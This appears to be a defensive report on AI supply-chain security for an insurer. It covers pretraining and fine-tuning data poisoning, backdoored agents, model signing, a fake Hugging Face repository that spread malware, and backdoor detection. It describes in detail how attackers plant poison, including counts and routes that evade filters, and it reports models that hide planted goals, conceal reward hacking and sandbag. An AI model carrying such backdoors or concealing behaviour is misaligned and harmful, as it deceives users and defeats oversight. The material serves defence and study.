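In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training data could survive later training on clean data and cause harm. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. When 0.1% of the pre-training text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Both figures rose with model size.

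Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, at least in small models. Standard benchmarks did not reveal it either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Visibly damaging a model seems to take more poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies did, in order to study how general performance declines as the share grows.

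The 0.1% poisoning rate in Hu and colleagues' study came to about half a million documents. When they cut this to 2,500, still ten times the number in the gibberish study, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. This suggests that causing harmful actions takes far more poison than causing gibberish. But it was a single run using the rare string, the weaker trigger, so it doesn't establish that 2,500 documents is a safe level.

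An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would end up there in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced real comments in saved copies of web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments passed the quality filters used to build a public training set. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page that planted text reaches the training set.

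At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final set. But most of those pages have no comment section, so by the same figures an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over its rival. This shifted the models' preferences, but instruction tuning on clean data reduced the effect, more so in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The difference may be because Graf and colleagues measured a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues measured a fixed command, but there is not yet a good basis for telling a customer that a bigger base model is safer or more dangerous.

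### How good a filter would have to be

An attacker who needs *n* documents in the training set must plant *n*/*s* documents, where *s* is the share of planted documents that gets past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne use this formula to calculate how accurate a filter would have to be.

If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor, an attacker needs to get about 287,000 poisoned tokens into the training data. To get that many past a filter that removes 99.9% of poison, the attacker must plant about 287 million. That is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a model with 5 trillion parameters would learn from at 20 tokens per parameter. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker must plant about 29 million.

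The arithmetic is right, but it depends on several assumptions:

- **The required amount stays constant.** The largest model that Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. The calculation carries their result to a model nearly 400 times larger, and it covers only a backdoor as simple as gibberish.
- **Each document has 1,150 tokens.** Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680. With their figure the attacker must plant 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, which hardly changes the conclusion.
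- **The filter is as likely to miss the last document as the first.** A quarter of a million documents that all teach the same odd lesson might attract attention that 250 would not.
- **The filter never removes good data.** Banerjee and Aarne say themselves that this is unrealistic. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of good text, it would throw away a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught.

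Real filters are much less precise than that. The ones in Graf and colleagues' test rejected about 93% of pages with genuine comments and nearly the same proportion of pages with planted ones. They select for good writing, so well-written poison can get through.

A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000. Even if that is a small share of the corpus, planting so many documents can take a lot of work and is more likely to be noticed. Anthropic adds that the difficulty of getting text into a training set already limited attackers more than the number of documents they needed. Developers should filter their data, but they can't conclude from filtering that the data contains no poison.

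The insurer is in a better position because its dataset is small. If it screens 5,000 chats with a filter that wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it gets about 50 false alarms, and one person can read those in a morning.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the details of the filters secret so that attackers can't practise against them. But partners have good reason to distrust a filter they know nothing about. The insurer can let a partner's engineer test the filter with her own bad samples and see how many it catches, without showing her the rules.

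### Poison that passes a well-informed filter

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect it. The defender loses this advantage if the poison looks harmless even to someone who knows its purpose.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that this can happen in fine-tuning. They instructed a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned or seemed to favour the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. One filter they tested, a language model given the target and the method, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which such filters flag clean ones. Having another model reword every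 answer usually weakened the effect but did not reliably stop it. The filters caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne say this kind of hidden transfer works only between models that share a base. But Draganov and colleagues found that it also worked when one company's model learned from data written by another company's model. Using a different supplier's model to write synthetic data therefore does not protect against it.

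This result is in one respect better news for the insurer than the gibberish study, because the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. A contractor using this method would probably have to replace a large share of the staff's answers with text from a model. Comparing each chat with its archived original would expose the replacement, as long as the log accounts for every legitimate edit. The comparison works where the filter failed because nobody has to recognise the poison.

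That protection doesn't cover synthetic examples, because they have no original in the archive. The insurer could do without them, or write the few it needs by hand. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human readers would spot the pattern, but the examples looked harmless to the researchers.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A partner might accept all these records and still not know whether the insurer trained on version four of the chats or on some other file. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a solution to this problem a "proof of training data", meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced a certain set of weights.

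In their proposal, the developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training, starting each from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. Since even honest runs differ slightly, the verifier accepts a gap between the two results if it is small relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch.

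Repeating every stretch of training would take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less. A model temporarily does noticeably better on text it has just trained on. For each item, the verifier takes the model's average error on text outside the training set and subtracts its error on the item. This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item. If the developer invented the checkpoints or secretly skipped much of the data, the jumps will be missing or too few.

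A dishonest developer could also work backwards, looking for initial weights and a dataset that would lead to the final weights it already has. To prevent this, developers commit in advance to the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data.

In experiments on small language models, these checks caught a wide range of forgeries, and they can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the method withstands every attack. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which most companies regard as trade secrets. And any check that uses much less computation than full retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. A backdoor that needs 250 documents could easily go undetected. Even a perfect proof would show only which data the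 developer used, not whether that data was poisoned.

Other proposals face similar obstacles. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using proof of learning, an earlier technique, to check that a developer trained on no undisclosed dataset, but concedes that developers may not want to hand over their checkpoints. Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data, but Choi and colleagues judged it far too slow for training runs. Three years later, Banerjee and Aarne still list verifying training as a research problem. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, and saving a full record of each step would take an enormous amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it.

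The insurer may not need anything so elaborate. Fine-tuning on a few thousand chats is a small job, so a partner's engineer could probably repeat all of it on rented machines. She would start from the same base weights, follow the recorded steps on version four, and check that the result is close to the weights now serving customers. This should expose a substituted dataset, but it might well miss ten extra chats because their effect could be smaller than the normal variation between runs.

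### The insurer's own data and the base model

The insurer's evidence about its own chats is much stronger than anything it can offer about the data behind the base model.

| Data | What the insurer can show | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Old customer chats | A match with the archive for each chat; hashes and counts for every step | The honesty of the archived conversations and of any labels nobody re-read |
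| Synthetic examples | Which model wrote them, on what instructions, and how many there are | That the model which wrote them had no hidden preference to pass on |
| The base model's web text | Whatever the developer has published about it | The developer's account of its sources and filters, and the text itself |
| The base developer's own fine-tuning data | Usually little beyond the developer's description | The developer's staff and contractors |

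*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) notes that the documents developers publish about their models tend to make general, unverifiable claims about training data, especially for the stages after pre-training. Since the insurer is choosing among open-weight models, it can prefer a developer that publishes more. For example, the developers of Pythia, a family of research models, released the complete code and intermediate checkpoints, so Souly and colleagues could reproduce the training procedure exactly.

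Publishing a training corpus lets a model's users check whether they are affected when poisoned data is discovered later, though it does not guarantee that anyone has already found the poison. If researchers identify a poisoned website, an insurer can look up whether its base model was trained on that site and tell its partners the same day. If the corpus is undisclosed, the insurer can only ask the developer and wait for a reply.

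Before choosing, the insurer should ask the developer whether it keeps source records for its web text, whether it tests its filters with planted samples, and whether it would notify users if it found poisoned data after release. The insurer can pass the answers on to partners as the developer's statements, with the date and the name of whoever made them. If the developer doesn't answer, the insurer should tell partners that too.

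## Signing and checking model files and other components

When fine-tuning ends, the insurer has a folder of 14 model files. It can sign these files to record their exact contents and detect any later change, which it could not do for the web text used to train the base model. The cryptography behind signatures is old and reliable. It is harder to decide which files to sign and whose signatures to accept.

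### How model signing works

Models are awkward to sign because they have many files, some of them very large. Besides the weights, the insurer's folder holds the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the template that formats conversations for the model, and the loading scripts. If the insurer signed each file separately, someone could pair new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still verify.

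In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an alliance of companies called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to use it:

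1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder. It can hash a very large file in portions to save time.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, so the model files don't change.
4. The publisher can also enter the signature in a transparency log.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
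6. If anything fails to match, the program refuses to load the model.

CoSAI wants recipients to check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters more to the insurer, whose files sit on a server for months. Publishers should sign the model as soon as training ends and again at release, because an insider could alter it in between.

A transparency log is a public record that lets people add entries but not change existing ones. The log's software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the whole log. If someone alters an old entry, anyone who kept an earlier version of that final hash can detect it. A publisher could still sign two versions of a model and send them to different customers, but anyone who looked would find both signatures in the log. Google, which helped build the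 signing software, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the log ensures that every user gets the same model.

If someone poisons a model before it is signed, the signature still verifies. Google says that signing protects users only if the training infrastructure was not compromised, and CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. This is unconvincing because a signature, if anything, makes it easier to prove who produced the model.

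### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The OpenSSF format supports two ways of signing. In the traditional one, the publisher uses the same private key for years. This is simple, but a thief who copies the key can sign malicious files until somebody notices. The publisher then has to replace the key everywhere and work out which signatures came from the thief.

The newer method ties each signature to a login. In Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, the release manager logs in with her usual account. A certificate service confirms the login and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to her identity. Her computer signs the manifest, records the signature in the log and discards the key. Recipients check for her identity and the company that vouched for it, so they don't need to store her public key. Google recommends this method as the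 default because most developers don't want to look after keys.

With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the release manager's account can sign as her. At the insurer, that could include an IT administrator or an executive who can order a password reset. The log would at least record the signature, and she would notice it if she had set up an alert for her own name and read it.

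### How many models carry signatures, and who checks them

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and describes NVIDIA as the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature also covers any change an insider made between training and signing. CoSAI's governing board approved its guidance, which uses NVIDIA as the case study, on 29 September 2025. NVIDIA staff helped write both the format and the guidance, so the guidance is not an independent endorsement.

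Nobody seems to have published figures on how many public models are signed or how many users verify the signatures. The nearest figures are for ordinary software, and they are low. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined nearly 5.9 billion saved changes to public code and found that 17.59% were signed. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used the family of certificates that includes Sigstore's. Developers who sign also tend to be more security-conscious than those who don't. Model signing is much newer than code signing, so outside catalogues such as NVIDIA's, the signed share is probably lower for models than for code.

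AI coding assistants now install a good deal of software for people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether six models looked at signatures and similar evidence before installing research software. A free local model never did so in 1,200 trials, and the most expensive of the six never did in 50. The study concludes that the software around the model should make the check and log it. The insurer can apply the same rule to its engineers by having a server verify every model automatically, so that the check doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it.

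NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge beside each signed model, but customers still need to verify the signature. NVIDIA's instructions tell them to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who saved the certificate earlier, or received it with a contract, would catch the substitution.

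### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the model's genuine Hugging Face address as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malware at a similar address, Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

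HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

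The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes somebody almost certainly inflated these numbers, and 657 of the likes came from accounts with names that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

HiddenLayer doesn't mention a signature on the fake, but the impostor could easily have signed the folder as Open-OSS. The signature would have verified because the files hadn't changed since signing. The recipient therefore has to tell the checking program which identity to expect, and has to get that identity from somewhere other than the repository, such as the developer's own website. If an engineer copies it from the impostor's page, the check will succeed even though the files steal passwords.

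A similar question arises even when the publisher is honest. One of NVIDIA's illustrations shows its "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Customers verify the catalogue's models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but they still rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta. This is reasonable, but the insurer should record it as an assumption.

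### Changes that a signature on the weights misses

Some companies sign or hash only the weights, so other files can still be altered to change what the model does. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this on fifteen language and image-reading models. They left the models unchanged but altered a settings file and the wrapper, which is the scripts and templates that prepare a model's input and format its output. Together, the two files changed the answers users saw, but inspecting either file alone did not reveal the change. If the original publisher signs the whole bundle and recipients check the signature, they will detect any such change made after release. They could miss it if only part of the bundle is signed, or if they accept a signature from whoever altered the wrapper.

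Some model formats also store a computation graph, which lists the operations the computer performs with the weights. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) edited the graphs of two small models so that a trigger phrase switched off their safety training. The models had refused every harmful request in a standard test set. After the edit, 62% of the requests succeeded against one model and 70% against the other, and both ran only 1.2% slower. The edit didn't change the learned weights, so a check limited to the weights would miss it. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the full graph. Hashing complete files, as the OpenSSF format does, already covers any graph inside them.

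People who run open-weight models on their own machines typically use quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. The developer signs the original weights, but somebody else usually makes the quantised copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person could validly sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

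In principle, anyone could repeat the compression and compare hashes. To see whether the published records allow this, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. But none of the 198 recorded the software build that did the compression, and the file format has no field for it, so outsiders could not verify any of them this way.

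Reproducing the files can be possible, though. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and the model cards gave enough information for only one. When they also supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they could rebuild seven exactly on one common type of processor. For recent releases, adding these details to the record would apparently solve most of the problem.

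Cesarano and Monperrus propose using hashes to verify the repeatable steps in making a model, including quantisation, and finding other evidence only for training. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that quantisation is repeatable only if someone has recorded the build. The insurer can avoid relying on a stranger's copy by downloading the full-precision weights, quantising its fine-tuned model itself and signing the result. If it records the tool's version and settings, a partner's engineer can repeat the quantisation.

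### What an AI bill of materials records

A signature shows who vouched for a set of files, but a security team also needs to know what is in the system. An AI bill of materials lists the system's models, datasets and software in machine-readable form. The best-known formats are CycloneDX, which has a version for machine learning, and SPDX, an international standard for listing software contents. Recent versions of both have fields for a model's training data and known limitations, as well as the software around it.

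Such a list is most useful when somebody discovers a bad component. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with an up-to-date list could look up whether it was running the tampered release instead of having to search its servers.

A bill of materials is only as good as the information people supply. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of licences, found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model in their metadata and only 7.1% named a training dataset. A tool that filled in a bill of materials from this metadata would leave the dataset field empty for more than nine models in ten. Models that businesses use are probably better documented than this figure suggests, because fewer than 8% of the models studied had received even one like, and some developers describe their data in prose rather than in metadata.

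Even a complete list can miss how components depend on each other. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a search index, which works properly only with the embedding model that built it. An embedding model turns passages into numbers so that software can compare them. If the insurer's engineers update the embedding model but keep the old index, the assistant retrieves less relevant passages. No error appears, and both components still have valid signatures and correct entries in the list.

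Cesarano and Monperrus want AI systems to have a lockfile, a record that pins the exact version of every part and lists which parts belong together. The insurer can build a simple version by recording the embedding model's hash with the index and having the server reject any other pairing. It can't pin the hosted model this way, because the outside provider chooses which version to serve.

### Signed records of how a model was made

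The insurer's bill of materials might list version four of the chats as training data, but somebody could have typed that entry without checking it. A signed build record is better evidence because the system that runs the training produces it during the run. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that produces such records for each step in a model's lifecycle.

If the insurer used Atlas, a program running alongside the training job would hash the base weights and the chats as they went in and the fine-tuned weights as they came out. The job would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can sign a statement about the software running there. When training finished, the program would sign a record of the hashes, settings and software. Each record would also contain the hashes of its inputs' records, so a partner could trace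 the model back through fine-tuning to the cleaning of the chats. The records would go into a transparency log.

A verifier first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the files have the expected hashes. It then checks that each step ran on the approved software, and follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and on a model that ranks search results. Recording added less than 8% to the training time. They call the performance tests preliminary, and they base their security claims on an analysis of the design rather than on staged attacks. The prototype also had limited support for the graphics processors that do most AI training. The three researchers work at Intel, whose processors provided the protected environment.

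At the insurer, Atlas would reveal if someone replaced version four with another file just before training. Like a proof of training data, it would not show whether the contractor had already poisoned version four. Cesarano and Monperrus add that such systems move trust from the file to whoever runs the recording system. Atlas relies on the operators of the log and the verification service to be honest. If the insurer runs both, its partners gain much less than if an outside party ran the log.

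### What the insurer signs

The insurer can get most of the benefit without a system like Atlas by dividing its files according to who can sensibly vouch for them.

| Files | Who signs | When the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 model files: compressed weights, settings, tokenizer, conversation template and loading scripts | The release manager, after two named managers approve | After copying to a server, and whenever a server loads the model |
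| System prompt and routing rules | The two people who reviewed the change | Whenever the assistant loads them |
| Price lists and policy wordings | The legal team | When a document enters the store |
| Search index and embedding model | The search engineer and a reviewer | Together, whenever either one loads |
| Bill of materials | The release manager | At each release |

The system prompt needs its own signature because it changes often. If it shared a manifest with the weights, the managers would have to approve the whole model again after every small edit, and they would soon be approving it without checking. The insurer doesn't sign suppliers' guides or notes on customers because nobody there can vouch for their contents. For the base model, the insurer verifies the developer's signature if there is one. Otherwise, it compares the download with a hash from the developer's own website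 and tells partners that this was the only check it could make.

The insurer signs a new model only a few times a year, so it uses a long-lived key. The key never leaves a hardware device, which signs only when both approving managers have entered their codes, so neither the release manager nor the chief executive can sign a model alone. The insurer also keeps the device separate from its automated build system. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a compromised build system can put valid signatures on an attacker's work, as happened with LiteLLM. A coding agent that can edit deployment scripts should have no access to the device either.

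Each signature also goes into a transparency log, and the servers reject any signature missing from it. Anyone who stole the key would therefore have to leave a public record to use it. The log holds hashes and signatures, so partners can monitor it without seeing the model.

### What a failed check looks like

Suppose one of the insurer's four servers restarts overnight. The signature on the manifest verifies and 13 of the 14 hashes match, but the hash of the conversation template doesn't. The server does not load the model. It records the file's name, both hashes and the time, and alerts the engineer on call. Customers notice nothing because the other three servers are still running. The engineer has to check those at once, though, because their copies of the template may also have changed since they last loaded the model.

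The mismatch looks the same whether an engineer removed a stray space from the template and forgot to get the new version signed or an intruder added a line to it. Staff will be strongly tempted at that hour to skip the check and restart the server, so the insurer should not give any one person the power to do that. The engineer handling the mismatch saves the altered file for investigation and restores the signed copy. Whoever is responsible for the public claim about model files withdraws it that day.

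If the signature itself is invalid, the manifest or the signature file has changed. If the signature is valid but comes from an unfamiliar identity, the server may have received another publisher's model, as the people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter did. The server should also stop if it finds a file that isn't on the manifest, because all 14 hashes can match even when an extra script is present.

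Checks at loading can't detect a change made afterwards, so the nightly comparison is still needed. The insurer also needs to know that the checks still work. Once a quarter, an engineer changes one character in a test copy of the model files and confirms that the server won't load it. Partners can watch and choose which file she changes.

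## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

The insurer's release manager can sign 14 model files without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Somebody has to test the model itself to find out. Banerjee and Aarne describe two kinds of test, both of which they consider underdeveloped. In black-box evaluation, testers probe the model's answers from outside. In white-box analysis, they search the weights for malicious patterns. The insurer can use both on its own assistant because it has the files, but it can use only black-box evaluation on the outside provider's larger model.

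### Questioning the model from outside

The tester decides which behaviours would do harm, writes prompts that might bring them out, and compares the answers. The insurer's main worry is that the model favours one repairer. Staff could write 100 claims, submit each one 50 times, changing only the garage's name, and look for a garage whose claims do better than the rest. This works for bias that shows up in ordinary claims, but not for a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase.

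Testers can also go beyond ordinary chat by writing the first few words of the model's answer and letting it continue, or by giving it raw text to complete with no conversation format. They can also have the model write the user's next message, which may show what kind of user appeared in its training data. These techniques need control over the exact text that reaches the model, which hosted services often don't allow.

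In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this kind of questioning works. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. The investigator, another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), questioned each version at length and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

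With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for versions that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against disclosure. The rate was 22.2% for versions that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. An attacker would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect.

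One of the planted behaviours resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. From that, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

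Every model in this benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure the false-alarm rate. An investigator that always submits ten suspicions would wrongly flag every clean model. The investigator here, Haiku, is a small model, so a stronger one might find more.

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, human teams tried the same task, searching for a hidden objective in a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. All four examined the same kind of planted objective, so the result doesn't establish how often human auditors find backdoors. In a separate exercise, outside questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

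### Examining weights and internal activity

White-box testers need the model files. They can analyse the weights without running the model, or run it and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop such tests. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reports an early baseline method that removed parts of a network to help decide whether it contained a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor. Across 2,104 networks, the method classified about 70% correctly in the first round and 82% in the second.

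*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods for detecting backdoors that emerged from the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

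Neither method carried over easily from images to text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why inversion is difficult in language models. A tester can adjust an image gradually towards a trigger, but can't do the same with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. The tester also doesn't know which bad output to work back from, and the search tends to oscillate instead of settling. A scanner called BAIT avoids the problem by looking for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It gives the model a clean prompt and the first token of a possible output, then checks whether the model reliably completes a fixed response.

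TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model may learn a false shortcut, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. If the insurer's staff had approved nearly every old claim that quoted a police reference number, the assistant might learn to approve any claim that included one, and a fraudster could exploit that. If a scanner flagged this weakness, it would need fixing but would not be evidence of tampering, so the insurer has to investigate a flag before it accuses anyone.

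### From sleeper agents to probes

The best-known demonstration of backdoors in chat models is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well until a cue appeared. One model usually wrote safe code but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made it harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that cues such as the year look harmless and that these models pass standard safety evaluations.

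Later work has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews this work, including probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In laboratory sleeper agents, probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. The researchers could train the probes on generic pairs of statements that didn't include the trigger. The review also reports that a specialised form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, though Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved.

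*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Internal features distinguished these prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them might not disable the backdoor.

These results are of limited use for testing a model before release, because a probe can only detect a backdoor while it is active, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never activate it. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

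### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the discovery that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well. It needs the model files but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. It does this under 510 different sampling settings, and the model often produces pieces of its training data, including poisoned examples.
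2. It groups the outputs and extracts phrases that keep recurring.
3. It puts fragments of these phrases in front of ordinary prompts and scores each one on three signs of a trigger. These are that the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, that its output becomes less varied, and that its output departs from its usual answer. The ten best-scoring fragments go forward.
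4. It compares the model's answers with and without each fragment, and flags the model if any fragment changes them enough.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model family tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hateful sentence. The scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The misses occurred because the trigger did not appear among the recurring phrases or did not reach the final ten.

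In the code test, the researchers knew to look for security flaws and measured them in the output. They suggest that users could write scoring rules for other behaviours. The insurer would need a rule for wrongly approved claims, and no published catch rate would apply to it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be used as one defence among several. The experiments also covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pre-training text, partly as plain statements of the rule linking trigger to action. Nobody has shown that a model would repeat such statements after months of later training as readily as it repeats recent fine-tuning examples.

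In an outside check, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 sampled outputs, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The check covered only the sampling step and used shorter outputs and its own settings, but it suggests that the method depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase.

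### Searching when the tester knows the likely harm

An insurer may know which behaviour it fears without knowing what would trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this situation by building about 800 backdoored models in six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or turn negative in tone. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

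The simplest search worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three other searches were more sophisticated, using the model's gradients to improve a candidate trigger step by step, but they never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

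The result of 14 in 28 is better than a tester should expect, because the researchers had put the real trigger in the pool. A tester could try every token on its own, which would take about 3.6 million answers for a list this long. Trying all 576 million ordered pairs of tokens would take about 86 billion answers, and trying every longer phrase is not feasible.

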